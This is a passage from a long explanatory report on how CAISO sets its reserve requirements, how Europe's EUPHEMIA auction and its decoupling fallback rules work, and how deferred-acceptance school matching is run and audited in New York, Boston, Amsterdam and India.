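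The review also cast doubt on the tests that had justified the switch. *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)* (Zhou, 2022) had reported similar coverage with a lower average requirement, but Jeong found that the data used to choose the model had been calculated by subtracting the forecast for the wrong interval.

The monitor recommended separate models for five uses: flexible ramping, a longer-range version of it, a planned day-ahead reserve, the operators' manual additions, and the sufficiency test. Utilities in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, CAISO's real-time market for much of the West, use the sufficiency test to show before each hour that they have enough flexible capacity. An area that fails can trade less with the others. The monitor wanted a simple formula for this test that utilities could calculate in advance. It also suggested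 returning to the histogram for both existing uses until CAISO had something better.

### The operator's reply

Nine days after the review, Motley, who ran CAISO's short-term forecasting, presented CAISO's own figures. In its area, the mosaic model had covered 96.0 per cent of upward errors with an average requirement of 1,040 MW, compared with 97.0 per cent and 1,141 MW for the histogram. Motley argued that the model did best at the extremes, setting a lower requirement when errors turned out small and covering more of the largest errors. Jeong's evening results, for a wider group of areas, do not show better coverage of the largest errors.

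Most of the 101 MW saving seems to come from accepting more shortfalls. If errors follow a bell curve, the histogram method would need about 1,062 MW for 96.0 per cent coverage, so better forecasting accounts for only about 22 MW of the saving. This rough estimate explains how CAISO and its monitor could look at similar numbers and disagree about whether the model was an improvement.

In February 2024, Motley (2024) told CAISO's board in *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* that the operator had decided to keep the model and change its data. The operator acknowledged that the model did worse on weekends and that coverage was slightly below target. It planned to pool weekday and weekend data. It also planned to replace the sample of the previous 180 days with the 90 days before the forecast date and the 90 days after the same date a year earlier. The new sample answers Harvey's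 point about sunsets, since a June forecast would no longer rely on December data.

CAISO later tuned the model separately for the day-ahead reserve. *Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (Steckel, 2025) describes simulations of the requirements for seven areas from May 2022 to May 2024. The team tested one setting at a time and kept the best value for the next test. It cut the sample from 180 days to 150, kept the hourly limit at the 99th percentile because lower percentiles reduced coverage, and based the limit for all hours on a larger sample.

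It also added a clustering program that flags odd data for a forecaster to accept or discard. Discarding data needs care because the reserve exists for unusual days, and deleting their data lowers the requirement. In Steckel's example, the program flagged a June day with a known computer fault and kept the day before, which had the same monsoon weather. Stricter settings threw out too many genuine forecast errors.

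Between the two rounds of tests, the team found that about half its data had forecasts shifted to the wrong hour. Correcting this lowered the reserve requirements and moved the highest ones to summer. It was at least the third data or coding error, after one in the histogram's code and one in the data behind the original choice of model. A better regression would not have prevented any of them.

CAISO ranked the settings by a score that averages coverage, the size of the requirement and the size of shortfalls. This score can only compare one setting with another. Harvey (2024), in *Mosaic Metrics Discussion*, had proposed a test of whether a forecast is worth using at all. For the day-ahead reserve, the test takes the smaller of the actual error and the reserve bought in each hour, multiplies it by the value of covering a megawatt-hour, and subtracts the cost of the reserve. If CAISO buys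 4,000 MW at $3 per MW and covering a megawatt-hour is worth $1,000, an hour with no upward error scores −$12,000 and an hour with a 500 MW error scores $488,000. The result depends heavily on the value assumed for covering a megawatt-hour, but the test at least puts shortfalls and costs in the same unit.

### What outsiders can check

CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Tariff* (2026) gives little detail about the model. The operator must determine a flexible ramping requirement for each run of the real-time market, using "tools as further described in the Business Practice Manual". CAISO controls the manual, so it can improve the regression without a case before the federal regulator, but participants have less say over a number that affects what they pay.

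CAISO makes up for some of this by publishing the model's input forecasts, fitted coefficients, histogram values and final requirements on its public data site. CAISO's *Recreating Mosaic Requirement With Data Available in OASIS* (2023), a guide with a companion spreadsheet, takes users through both stages for one interval on 24 January 2023.

The first attempt to recreate the official figure gave 963 instead of 832, because the site rounded the coefficients to five decimal places. The coefficient *a* multiplies the square of the forecast, so with a solar forecast of 15,347 MW, a rounding error of 0.000005 in *a* shifts the result by almost 1,200 MW. The two figures agreed after CAISO added more digits. The guide also showed utilities how to estimate the next day's requirement from their own forecasts, though only the upper limits were certain in advance.

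CAISO's *Recreating Mosaic Requirement for Imbalance Reserves With Data Available in OASIS* tries to recreate the day-ahead reserve requirement from data on the OASIS site. It was published in December 2025, five months before the reserve went into use, when a defect in the test version of the site still prevented a full replication.

Recreating the requirement confirms that CAISO applied its published coefficients correctly, but not that the coefficients fit the past data. Jeong tried to refit them and got similar requirements but often different coefficients, because so few observations affect the fit and the fitting algorithm is not public. The vendor that built the regression did not give even CAISO the usual diagnostic statistics.

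The quality of the forecasts is a separate question that takes many hours of results to answer, because no single hour can prove a 97.5th percentile wrong. Over 1,000 independent hours, a model that meets the target should fall short about 25 times, give or take 5, and one that covers only 96 per cent about 40 times, so a checker could tell them apart. But Jeong found that errors 15 minutes apart had a correlation of 0.78, which fell to 0.4 after an hour and 0.08 after three. Shortfalls therefore come in clusters, and a checker needs a longer record than independent errors would require.

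### The day-ahead reserve and the regional market

On 1 May 2026 CAISO opened its day-ahead auction to areas outside its own, starting with the two run by the utility PacifiCorp. The same day it began buying "imbalance reserves", which cover errors between the day-ahead forecast and the real-time market. These errors are much larger than those the flexible ramping product covers. In Jeong's 2023 data for CAISO's area, upward errors had a standard deviation of 1,395 MW measured from the day before and 509 MW measured from the 15-minute market.

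The new imbalance reserves also cost much more than flexible ramping. CAISO's *Section 12 Flexible Ramping Product* puts payments for upward and downward flexible ramping at under $1,000 each in January 2026. Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026) puts the cost of imbalance reserves at $10.6 million from May to July, or about $4,800 an hour. If the model's forecast had been 10 per cent too high, the extra cost at the same prices would be about $4 million a year.

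So far the reserve has been cheap, costing less than $5 per megawatt in most hours. Areas failed the day-ahead sufficiency test on only three days, and a shortage of imbalance reserves caused the failures on two of them. Operators also made far fewer additions by hand. They made none in May, made some on two days in June, and averaged 125 MW in July, compared with 835 MW in July 2025. This drop is encouraging because the new reserve was meant to cover much of the same uncertainty through an open auction. But Hildebrandt's memo covers prices, payments and test failures and gives no coverage rate, so it doesn't show whether the requirement was the right size.

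The largest mistake Hildebrandt reported was in ordinary accounting. CAISO had paid PacifiCorp's areas about $3.2 million over the three months as their share of the charges for crowded transmission lines. The monitor estimated that share at about $30,000 and expects CAISO to correct the payments. In August, CAISO told participants in *Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM) Performance* (2026) that the results were preliminary, and it is publishing monthly reports for the first half-year.

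CAISO has followed the monitor's 2023 advice only in part. The day-ahead reserve has its own settings but still uses the two-stage mosaic. In December 2025 the monitor was still describing the mosaic method in its reports on the sufficiency test (e.g. Narasimhan, 2025, *2025 Q3 WEIM Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Report*). The real-time product still looks only minutes ahead, while operators worry about the next few hours. *Recommendation to increase the FRP uncertainty horizon* (Westendorf, 2025) urged CAISO to extend the product's horizon, and the monitor repeated the request in July 2026.

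## Europe's daily electricity auction and its fallback rules

Exchanges and grid operators in 27 European countries clear the next day's electricity in one joint calculation, the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), whereas CAISO's day-ahead auction has only begun to include its neighbours. SDAC's algorithm, EUPHEMIA, cleared about 1,900 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 5.2 million MWh on an average day, according to the NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025*. The committee represents Europe's power exchanges, which the law calls nominated electricity market operators (NEMOs).

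American operators run both the auction and the grid. In Europe, 16 exchanges collect the orders and 30 separate grid operators supply the network limits, so the solver, EUPHEMIA, depends on dozens of other systems to deliver data on time. In June 2019, June 2024 and January 2026, one of those systems failed or ran late, and a joint auction broke up even though EUPHEMIA was working.

### One calculation for 27 countries

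Every morning, the grid operators tell the exchanges how much power can cross each border the next day. Traders send their orders to an exchange. Some countries have several competing exchanges, such as Germany, where traders can choose between EPEX SPOT, Nord Pool and EXAA. At noon the exchanges close their order books and send them to EUPHEMIA, which combines them and sets one price for each quarter-hour in each bidding zone, usually a country or part of one. A buyer can therefore get power sold on another exchange in another country without arranging its transmission across the border.

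PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024), by the exchanges that developed the algorithm, gives its two aims. The accepted orders must produce the largest possible economic surplus, and the resulting flows must stay within the network's limits. The surplus is

Σₒ x(o)·p(o)·q(o),

where p is an order's price limit, q its quantity (positive for buyers, negative for sellers) and x the share of it that EUPHEMIA accepts. If a buyer who would pay €80 gets a megawatt-hour that a seller offers at €30, the surplus is €50, however the market price divides it.

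Some of the surplus goes to the grid operators. Suppose the price is €40 per MWh in a windy zone and €60 next door, and the line between them is full at 100 MW. For one hour's imports, buyers pay €6,000, sellers receive €4,000, and the line's owner receives the remaining €2,000. The NEMO Committee's *Maximizing economic welfare in Euphemia* compares the owner to a trader who buys in the exporting zone and sells in the importing one.

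On some borders the limit is a fixed number of megawatts. But power sold from France to Germany also flows through Belgium, so much of the continent uses a "flow-based" limit on each critical part of the network:

Σ_z f(l, z)·NP(z) ≤ R(l).

Here NP(z) is zone *z*'s net exports, f(l, z) is the share of them that loads network element *l*, and R(l) is the capacity left on that element. If the share is 0.3 for the exporting zone and −0.2 for the importing zone, a trade of 1,000 MW puts 300 + 200 = 500 MW on the element. Trades between other countries may need the same 500 MW, so EUPHEMIA has to solve for all zones together.

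### Blocks that the price would have paid

American power plant owners report start-up costs to their auctions. A European owner can instead include them in a block order, an offer at a single price for several hours that EUPHEMIA must accept or reject as a whole. If a plant costs €30 per MWh to run and €4,000 to start, its owner can offer 100 MW for eight hours at €35 per MWh. The extra €5 on each of the 800 MWh covers the start-up cost. Owners can also make one block depend on another, or offer several schedules for a plant, of which EUPHEMIA accepts at most one.

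Blocks make it hard to find prices that fit every order. Suppose buyers in a zone want 100 MWh for one hour at almost any price. One seller offers up to 90 MWh at €30 and another up to 100 MWh at €60, and both would sell any part of that. A third seller offers a block of 20 MWh at €40. The cheapest solution takes 80 MWh from the first seller and the block from the third, for €3,200. But the first seller would then have 10 MWh left at €30, so the price would have to be €30, and the third seller would lose €200.

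An American operator would accept the block and cover its €200 loss with a make-whole payment. European rules do not allow an accepted block to lose money at the market price and provide no such payment, so EUPHEMIA has to reject the block. It instead buys 90 MWh at €30 and 10 MWh at €60, for €3,300, and the price rises to €60. At that price the block would have made a €400 profit. Traders call it a "paradoxically rejected" block.

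In this example the European rule raises the cost of production by €100 and nearly doubles what buyers pay. In return, everyone in the zone trades at one published price, with no side payments.

According to N-SIDE, the company that develops EUPHEMIA, the main search looks for the best combination of orders, and EUPHEMIA then checks that prices exist to support it. In the example, the combination with the block fails the check, so EUPHEMIA rules it out and continues searching. Once EUPHEMIA has one valid answer, it uses the remaining time to look for better ones.

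In 2025 an average auction had about 6,000 block orders and 13 paradoxical rejections, up from 8 a year earlier. At the published prices, the rejected blocks would together have earned about €60,700 a day, and €1.37 million on the worst day. These sums overstate what the rule costs society, because accepting the blocks would have changed the prices.

### Half an hour to solve it

On 30 September 2025 the exchanges moved from 24 hourly prices a day to 96 quarter-hourly ones. They also raised EUPHEMIA's time limit, as the NEMO Committee told market participants. The annual report's figures show how much the problem grew:

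| Daily average | 2024 | After the change, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the supply and demand curves | 227,000 | 891,000 |
| Block orders | 4,800 | 8,100 |
| Minutes to the first solution | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Time limit in minutes | 17 | 30 |

The slowest first solution of 2025 took 16.9 minutes, which is well within the new limit but would have met the old one by only six seconds.

EUPHEMIA's answers are very close to the best possible. Between mid-March and December 2025 the optimality gap averaged €25,247 and ranged from €736 to €244,875, so EUPHEMIA never proved that it had found the best answer. The NEMO Committee gives the average as 0.0002 per cent of the surplus, but that percentage is low partly because the surplus is so large. The surplus averages €11.8 billion a day, or about €2,270 per MWh, largely because many buyers bid far more than they expect to pay. At a more typical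 €80 per MWh, the average gap is about 0.006 per cent of the value of the day's trade and the largest about 0.06 per cent. Both are below the 0.1 per cent used in the tests on American auctions.

As in America, a tiny gap in the total does not guarantee that each participant gets the same result every time. EUPHEMIA runs several searches in parallel, so two runs on the same data can end differently. When the exchanges repeated the 2025 auctions, 98.8 per cent of the values matched on average. The differences averaged 0.4 per cent of the results and reached 6.8 per cent on the worst day.

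EUPHEMIA also has a "deterministic" setting, which measures the search in computing steps instead of seconds. Repeated runs with that setting all matched exactly. An auditor with the order books and the software could therefore reproduce a result, but nobody can be sure of doing that for the American spectrum auction.

European rules make the exchanges publish a detailed description of the algorithm and update it with every new version, but access to the order books is limited, so a trader whose block was rejected can't rerun the auction. The exchanges say that regulators have full audit rights, simulation tools and access to the data. The NEMO Committee (2025) made this point while opposing a proposal to take the calculation away from its members, so it had an interest in the outcome.

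### The timetable for a late auction

In the spectrum auction, a timeout froze one station's price and the bidding went on. If EUPHEMIA has no confirmed result by its deadline, the entire joint auction breaks up. The exchanges call this "full decoupling". If only one exchange or border has a problem, they can drop it and continue with the rest, which they call "partial decoupling". The NEMO Committee's *SDAC Fallback Manual* sets out the steps. This is the version in force from 20 May 2026, in Central European time:

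| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | Any border without valid capacity figures leaves the joint auction |
| 12:00 | Exchanges close their order books |
| 12:35 | If an order book is missing, traders get a warning of partial decoupling |
| 12:55 | Earliest publication of results on a normal day |
| 13:00 | If the order book is still missing, partial decoupling begins |
| 13:05–13:20 | The remaining exchanges reopen their books so that traders can change their orders |
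| 13:50 | If there are still no final results, traders get a warning of full decoupling |
| 14:20 | Full decoupling begins |
| About 15:00 | Exchanges publish the results of local auctions |
| 20:00 | Latest time for Nordic and Baltic results |

On some decoupled borders, the Joint Allocation Office (JAO), a company that sells cross-border capacity for the grid operators, runs a "shadow auction". Normally a trader bids only for electricity, and EUPHEMIA calculates how much power crosses the border. In a shadow auction, the trader buys the right to send power across the border before knowing the electricity price on either side, and then has to buy the power on one side and sell it on the other.

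The Nordic and Baltic countries have a different fallback. They always stay coupled with one another. Because their deadlines are later, their exchanges can spend the afternoon repairing a fault and then hold a regional auction.

The timetable is detailed enough that nobody has to improvise, but when the exchanges followed it in June 2024, their customers still got a very bad result.

### 25 June 2024

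The fault began at 10:08, after EPEX SPOT installed an upgrade to its auction trading system. Customers could no longer reach the system. Staff switched off the new feature, but the system remained too slow for traders to connect.

At 11:30 EPEX SPOT reported the problem to OMIE, the Spanish and Portuguese exchange, which was coordinating the joint auction that day. OMIE called an incident committee at 11:45, and the exchanges agreed to keep all order books open until 12:20. At 12:20 EPEX SPOT still could not collect its orders. OMIE warned of partial decoupling at 12:40. The warning left out Nord Pool's Nordic markets, and a correction followed about ten minutes later.

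EPEX SPOT dropped out of the joint auction when the deadline, then 13:05, passed. Because the Nordic and Baltic countries have to stay together, Nord Pool's order books for that region left too, although nothing was wrong with them.

The remaining exchanges reopened their books from 13:10 to 13:25 so that traders could see the results of the shadow auctions and adjust their orders. But JAO had received messages naming the wrong borders and did not get a correct list until 13:16. It published its first results at 13:27, two minutes after the books had closed, and its last at 13:59. The official report (SDAC, 2024) says the results were available within minutes of the reopening, but the timings in its tables contradict this.

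EUPHEMIA started at 13:30. EPEX SPOT's system began responding normally again at 13:38, 33 minutes too late. EUPHEMIA finished at 13:49, and the results became final at 14:09, about an hour later than usual.

EPEX SPOT then ran separate auctions for the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Austria and Poland, and one for Germany and Luxembourg together. It published results at 15:06, 24 minutes before traders had to tell the grid operators what they would deliver. The Nordic and Baltic exchanges reopened their books from 16:20 to 16:40 and published results at 17:40, and the security of the grid was never in danger.

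### One country, two prices

Germany, France and the other countries where EPEX SPOT ran its own auctions now had two prices for each hour. Orders on EPEX SPOT had to clear within each country, with no imports or exports. Orders on Nord Pool and EXAA stayed in the joint auction, and only they could use the cross-border capacity.

A small shortage can raise the price sharply. Suppose an exchange's customers want 1,000 MWh, local plants offer 900 MWh at up to €60 per MWh, and the last 100 MWh normally comes from abroad at €70. Without imports, the exchange has to accept the next local offer, which might be €1,500. All buyers then pay that price, so losing 100 MWh of imports costs them an extra €1.43 million.

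Traders questioned the prices immediately. The next day, EPEX SPOT replied in *Decoupling Session was run according to procedures of Single Day-Ahead Coupling* (2024) that they were "correctly calculated" from the orders it had received. In its later *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024), the exchange acknowledged that the two sets of prices had "diverged significantly", especially in Germany, Austria and France, and that the lack of cross-border capacity could make price peaks worse. Correctly calculated prices could still be harmful because the fault lay in the problem the fallback rules gave the exchange to solve.

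Neither statement estimates the incident's total cost. SDAC gives figures only for the grid operators, who paid €989,826 to holders of long-term rights to use the affected borders and took in €82,648 from the shadow auctions. The financial effect on traders was probably much larger. EPEX SPOT's local auctions in western Europe covered 1,271,002 MWh, so each €10 per MWh that decoupling added to the average price would have moved about €12.7 million from buyers to sellers. Without an official figure, buyers and the exchange had no agreed starting point for arguing about compensation.

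The shadow auctions did little to help. On the cable from Norway to the Netherlands, traders bought rights to at least 425 MW in every hour of the day and scheduled no power. On the cable from Norway to Germany, they used about 15 per cent of what they bought. A likely reason is that the Norwegian price came out at 17:40, so a trader who committed to a delivery in the early afternoon could not know what the power would cost.

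### What changed afterwards

The partial decoupling in June 2024 was the sixth since February 2014, in more than 3,700 joint auctions. An earlier one, on 7 June 2019, also began at EPEX SPOT, when a customer's order of a type that the exchange's system did not support kept its order book from reaching EUPHEMIA. The 2024 fault came from the exchange's own upgrade. More testing of EUPHEMIA would not have prevented either failure, because the missing orders never reached it.

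The central systems that run EUPHEMIA had four incidents in 2025, mostly database problems and adjustments after the move to quarter-hourly prices. No decoupling occurred that year.

After the June 2024 decoupling, SDAC recommended clearer communication between exchanges, grid operators and JAO, and more training in the different kinds of decoupling. These measures address the confusion over the list of shadow auctions but would not have narrowed the gap between the two German prices. Under the current manual, the loss of EPEX SPOT's order books in western Europe and Poland still counts as affecting no bidding zone or border, because other exchanges remain in each country. The manual's stated principle is to keep as many zones and borders coupled as possible. It does not take into account how many orders are left on each side, which largely determined how much harm the decoupling did.

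The grid operators of the Hansa region, which covers the borders between Scandinavia and the continent, want to go further. They argue that decouplings have repeatedly shown the shadow auction not to be "an efficient and robust fallback". On the borders between Denmark and its southern neighbours, the capacity already goes to the intraday market instead, partly because the Danish grid operator cannot take part in shadow auctions. Traders in that market can use the capacity after they know the day-ahead prices, but it no longer helps to set those prices.

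A more ambitious proposal, in a draft revision of the EU's market rules, would put a single operator in charge of the joint calculation. The exchanges say the European Commission lacks the power to do this and has not shown that it is needed. A single operator would not have prevented the failure of June 2024 if traders still had to submit orders through the exchanges' own systems.

### A late security analysis in January 2026

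After the day-ahead auction, European traders can adjust their positions in three intraday auctions, at 15:00, 22:00 and 10:00. These auctions also use EUPHEMIA, but they leave much less time to recover from a failure. If a problem in one country isn't reported early enough, the auction goes ahead only in Italy and Greece.

Before Spain and Portugal can join the 15:00 auction, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has to check that the grid can safely carry the day-ahead results. OMIE needs that analysis by 14:55. At 14:18 on 15 January 2026, Red Eléctrica wrote that it expected to miss the deadline. OMIE had until 14:30 to withdraw Spain and Portugal from the auction, which would have let everyone else continue. OMIE asked for a firm answer, but Red Eléctrica could not give one.

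OMIE had withdrawn from an auction earlier that week after Red Eléctrica confirmed that its analysis would be late. The analysis then arrived at 14:50, before the deadline but too late for OMIE to rejoin, so OMIE had a reason to hesitate before withdrawing again. This time it stayed in, and the analysis did not arrive. At 15:12 the system automatically cut off every market except Italy and Greece, according to a report five days later by SIDC (2026), the exchanges and grid operators that jointly run the intraday market.

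An unnecessary withdrawal by OMIE would keep Spain and Portugal out of one auction, whereas its decision to stay in when the analysis was late cancelled the auction for more than 20 countries. The rules still left the choice to OMIE alone, which had just suffered the consequences of being too cautious.

OMIE has since replaced judgement with a fixed rule. If Red Eléctrica expects a delay, it must send a set message before 14:25, and OMIE then asks to withdraw. The NEMO Committee's procedure also allows a country to be removed manually after 14:25 if its security analysis is late. SIDC criticised the design itself, saying that cancelling the auction across Europe over a local problem made it less robust.

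The January failure was one of several. MCSC (2026), the committee that steers the joint markets, lists six disrupted intraday auctions between 14 November and 10 December 2025. For the whole of 2025, the exchanges report a success rate of 99.18 per cent, which is the rate that results from counting only the 9 cancelled auctions out of 1,095 as failures. Another 13 auctions had automatic partial decouplings like the one in January. Counting those as failures too lowers the rate to 98.0 per cent, or about one failure every seventeen days.

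## School and college matching in New York, Boston and India

Assigning pupils to schools is an easier computing problem than the one EUPHEMIA solves. Software can find a correct assignment for a million applicants in minutes, while EUPHEMIA can search for half an hour without proving that it has found the best answer. The problems in New York, Boston, Amsterdam and India came from the rules, the data and what officials told families.

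### Deferred acceptance, step by step

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published deferred acceptance, the procedure behind the earlier example of doctors and hospitals, in 1962. In school admissions, schools rank pupils by exam marks, home address, a lottery number or some mix of these. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, economists who advised New York, describe the version in which pupils propose in *The New York City High School Match*:

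1. Each pupil applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the highest-ranked and rejects the rest.
3. Step 2 repeats until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

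Suppose three schools have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | River | Park | Hill |
| Ben's list | Park | River | Hill |
| Cleo's list | Park | River | Hill |
| Park's ranking | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| River's ranking | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Hill's ranking | Ben | Ana | Cleo |

Ana applies to River, while Ben and Cleo apply to Park. Park holds Cleo and rejects Ben. Ben applies to River, which prefers him to Ana and rejects her. Ana applies to Park, which prefers her to Cleo and rejects Cleo. Cleo applies to River, which keeps Ben, so she goes to Hill. The final match is Ana at Park, Ben at River and Cleo at Hill.

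This match is stable because no pupil and school would both prefer each other to their current match. Cleo would prefer Park or River, but each has a pupil it ranks above her. Ana would prefer River, but River ranks Ben above her. Ben would prefer Park, but Park ranks Ana above him. For a family, stability means that no child with lower priority got a place that their own child would have preferred.

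Pupils have no reason to misreport their preferences. Once everyone else has submitted a list, the set of schools that would take Ana if she listed no other school is fixed. It contains Park and Hill but not River, because Ben would take River from her. Her own list cannot add a school to the set, and the procedure gives her the school in it that she ranks highest. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that pupils cannot manipulate this version. No stable procedure rules out manipulation by schools.

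The computation is small because no pupil applies to the same school twice. In India's 2015 joint engineering admissions, 153,000 candidates listed about 85 programmes each, so one run processed at most about 13 million applications.

### New York's three rounds of letters

Before New York changed its system in 2003, pupils could list up to five of more than 500 high-school programmes. The programmes answered by letter, each pupil could accept one offer and one waiting-list place, and programmes with places left made new offers. The city stopped too soon, after three rounds. Only about 50,000 of almost 100,000 pupils received an offer at first, and about 17,000 of those received several. About 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. Many schools also hid places from the city to fill them later.

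New York's new system, for pupils entering high school in autumn 2004, used pupil-proposing deferred acceptance and let pupils list up to 12 programmes. It placed over 70,000 pupils at a school on their first list, more than 20,000 more than the previous year. Another 7,600 got a place from a second list of schools with room, and about 3,000 did not get a place at any school they had chosen.

The algorithm was not the only cause of the fall from 30,000 to 3,000. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of it to longer lists and to giving each pupil a single offer. The 3,000 also leaves out about 8,000 applicants who left the city's public schools and 2,000 who stayed at their current school, and the economists do not say whether the city counted the earlier 30,000 the same way. Better evidence of improvement is that at least 3,000 more pupils than before got one of their first five choices.

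*The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017), a later evaluation by two of the designers and a colleague, estimated that the new system achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain in pupils' welfare over sending everyone to a neighbourhood school. Coordinating the offers mattered more than any further change to the algorithm, which supports the view that the single offer mattered most. The pupils who gained most, both in welfare and in later achievement, were those whom the old system would probably have placed by administrative decision.

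Local rules weakened the guarantee that pupils could safely rank programmes in their true order of preference. A pupil who liked 15 competitive programmes but could list only 12 had to guess which three to drop, and over 22,000 pupils listed the full 12 in the first year. Some programmes automatically admitted pupils with reading scores in the top 2 per cent, but only if the pupil ranked the programme first. A pupil who preferred another programme had to choose between ranking it first and keeping the guaranteed place.

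Just over 5,100 pupils appealed in the first year, and the city granted about 2,600 appeals case by case. Around 300 came from pupils who had received their first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that some of them had poor information about new programmes and that 13-year-olds may not have settled preferences, problems that a correct algorithm cannot fix.

### Boston and the families who ranked honestly

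Boston's old rule was meant to give pupils their first choice. Each school filled its places from pupils who had ranked it first, then from those who had ranked it second, and so on, and every admission was final. In the example, Ana gets River and Cleo gets Park in the first round. Ben's next choice, River, ranks him above everyone else but is already full, so he goes to Hill. If he had listed River first, he would have got it, and Ana would have found Park full and gone to Hill.

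If families rank schools honestly, the old rule gives two of the three pupils their first choice and deferred acceptance gives none. A school district that counts first choices would therefore prefer the old rule, but the count is unreliable because parents who understand that rule put a safe school first, and the district records it as the one they wanted.

*The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, reports that the Boston Globe covered the problem with the city's school assignment system after two economists wrote about it in 2003. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to switch to deferred acceptance. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), by economists who advised the city, found that some parents paid close attention to which schools would fill up while others did not, and that many pupils who got no school on their list could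 have had one by ranking the same schools differently.

The city therefore changed the rule partly for fairness. The old rule rewarded families who knew how to use it strategically and disadvantaged those who did not, which the economists call a critical argument in the decision. For a public body, this is a stronger argument than efficiency, because it has a duty to the families who just follow the instructions on the form.

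### What a published cutoff proves

A cutoff is the rank of the last pupil a school admitted. A pupil ranked 4,000th was correctly refused if the school's cutoff is 3,600, but wrongly refused if it is 4,200. A family can check its result using only the pupil's rank, its list and the cutoffs of the schools it listed above the one it got.

Reserved places complicate the check, because a pupil may qualify for both a reserved place and an open one, each with its own cutoff. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) proposes that pupils follow a fixed order, either reserved places first or open places first. It also shows that if pupils can verify a one-stage matching rule this way, the rule must be stable. This is because in an unstable match, some school has refused a pupil and admitted another with lower priority, so the refused pupil can see that the school's cutoff is below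 their own rank.

But a match can pass every family's check even when another stable match would be better for the candidates. The technical report on India's admissions, *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019), has an example with three candidates and three programmes, in which each programme's top-ranked candidate is the one who likes it least. All three candidates get their first choice if the candidates propose and their last choice if the programmes propose, and both matches are stable. When the programmes propose, every cutoff is rank 1, so each candidate finds that they were below the cutoff for the programmes they preferred. The candidates would have to pool their lists and ranks to discover that a better stable match existed.

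An authority could also secretly hold places back. If a school with 100 places admits 80 pupils and publishes the 80th pupil's rank as its cutoff, every refusal will be consistent with that cutoff, so someone has to compare the number of pupils admitted with the number of places to detect the problem.

*Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) shows that telling applicants their own results takes much less information than proving that the whole match is correct. One cutoff for each of New York's 700 or so programmes would take about 12,000 bits, or a sixth of a bit for each of the city's 70,000 applicants. The information needed for a proof grows at least in proportion to the number of applicants, so a short public notice cannot replace an auditor with access to all the lists.

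### New York's lottery numbers

In 2020 the pandemic stopped state tests, and New York moved to lotteries for all middle schools and some selective high schools. In 2021 nearly 5,000 high-school applicants, or 7 per cent, got none of their choices, and the share reached 18 per cent in one Manhattan district. When parents asked to see their children's lottery numbers, the city replied that the numbers were random but too long for families to understand.

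Marian's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* describes how New York parents got their children's lottery numbers. A parent group urged families to file requests under the state's Freedom of Information Law, since parents have a legal right to see the information behind a child's admission. The city gave in and, after the 2021 match, sent the numbers to parents who asked by email. In 2022 it put them in applicants' online accounts a week before the deadline, and in later seasons it showed them from the start.

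New York's lottery numbers are strings of 32 characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f, and the lowest string goes first. The first two characters are enough to estimate a pupil's place in the list. There are 256 possible pairs, and "3a" is the 59th, so a pupil whose number starts with it is about 23 per cent of the way down. Marian, a computer scientist, worked out the sorting order from results that parents shared, because the city at first declined to explain it.

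A lottery number is of limited use without the cutoffs, which the city refused to release. In September 2021 it told one requester that no list of them existed and that making one would mean matching records across several computer systems. Marian finds this worrying, because the matching software must already have all the data in one place, and anyone checking the match would produce the cutoffs in the process. The city has never explained how it checks its matches. Parents, not officials, caught errors in an earlier match, run soon after a new contractor took over.

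Marian therefore asked parents to report the first two characters of their child's lottery number, the school they got and the schools they had ranked higher. If the worst number among children admitted to a school starts with "52" and the best among those refused starts with "5a", the cutoff is about a third of the way down the lottery order. The survey received 253 high-school responses in 2022 and 647 in 2023, and covered about a quarter of the schools. Only 7 to 9 per cent of respondents were from low-income families, compared with about 72 per cent of applicants. This bias leaves gaps for schools where poorer families apply, but it does not make the cutoffs wrong.

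The survey found that essays mattered much less than families thought. Beacon High School, one of the city's most popular, admitted only pupils with a perfect essay score and a lottery number starting with 6 or lower. Pupils with higher numbers had written essays, and teachers had marked them, with no effect on admission there. Parents also noticed a fault in the waiting lists. The city had promised each pupil a new random number for every list, but in July 2022 it confirmed that it had not redrawn the numbers for some schools.

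The city now discloses much more. NYC Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* says that middle- and high-school applicants can see their number once they start an application, and prints the line of Python code that generates it. The code uses no information about the pupil, which answers the suspicion that the numbers favour certain groups, but publishing it does not show that the match used the numbers correctly. High-school applicants also see their predicted chance of an offer at most programmes, based partly on their number. This helps families write their lists, but they cannot use it to check last year's result, as they could with a cutoff.

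### Swapping places in Amsterdam

New York gives each pupil one lottery number for all schools, which many parents think is unfair to pupils who draw a bad number. Amsterdam used a separate lottery for every school when a notary ran deferred acceptance there on 3 June 2015, according to Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015) in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*.

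Separate lotteries can leave two pupils each holding the place the other wants, as Ana and Ben do in the example. A court case that summer was brought to let pupils swap. *The Amsterdam court rules on school choice* (2015) reports that the judge refused, partly because trading would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists. In the example, a swap would harm Cleo by giving Ben a place at Park, where she ranks above him. The judge also found that the rules had been clear and that allowing trades would make the system unusable in future. The concern about future use is reasonable, because if pupils could trade, families would have a reason to list popular schools they did not want, just to have a place to trade.

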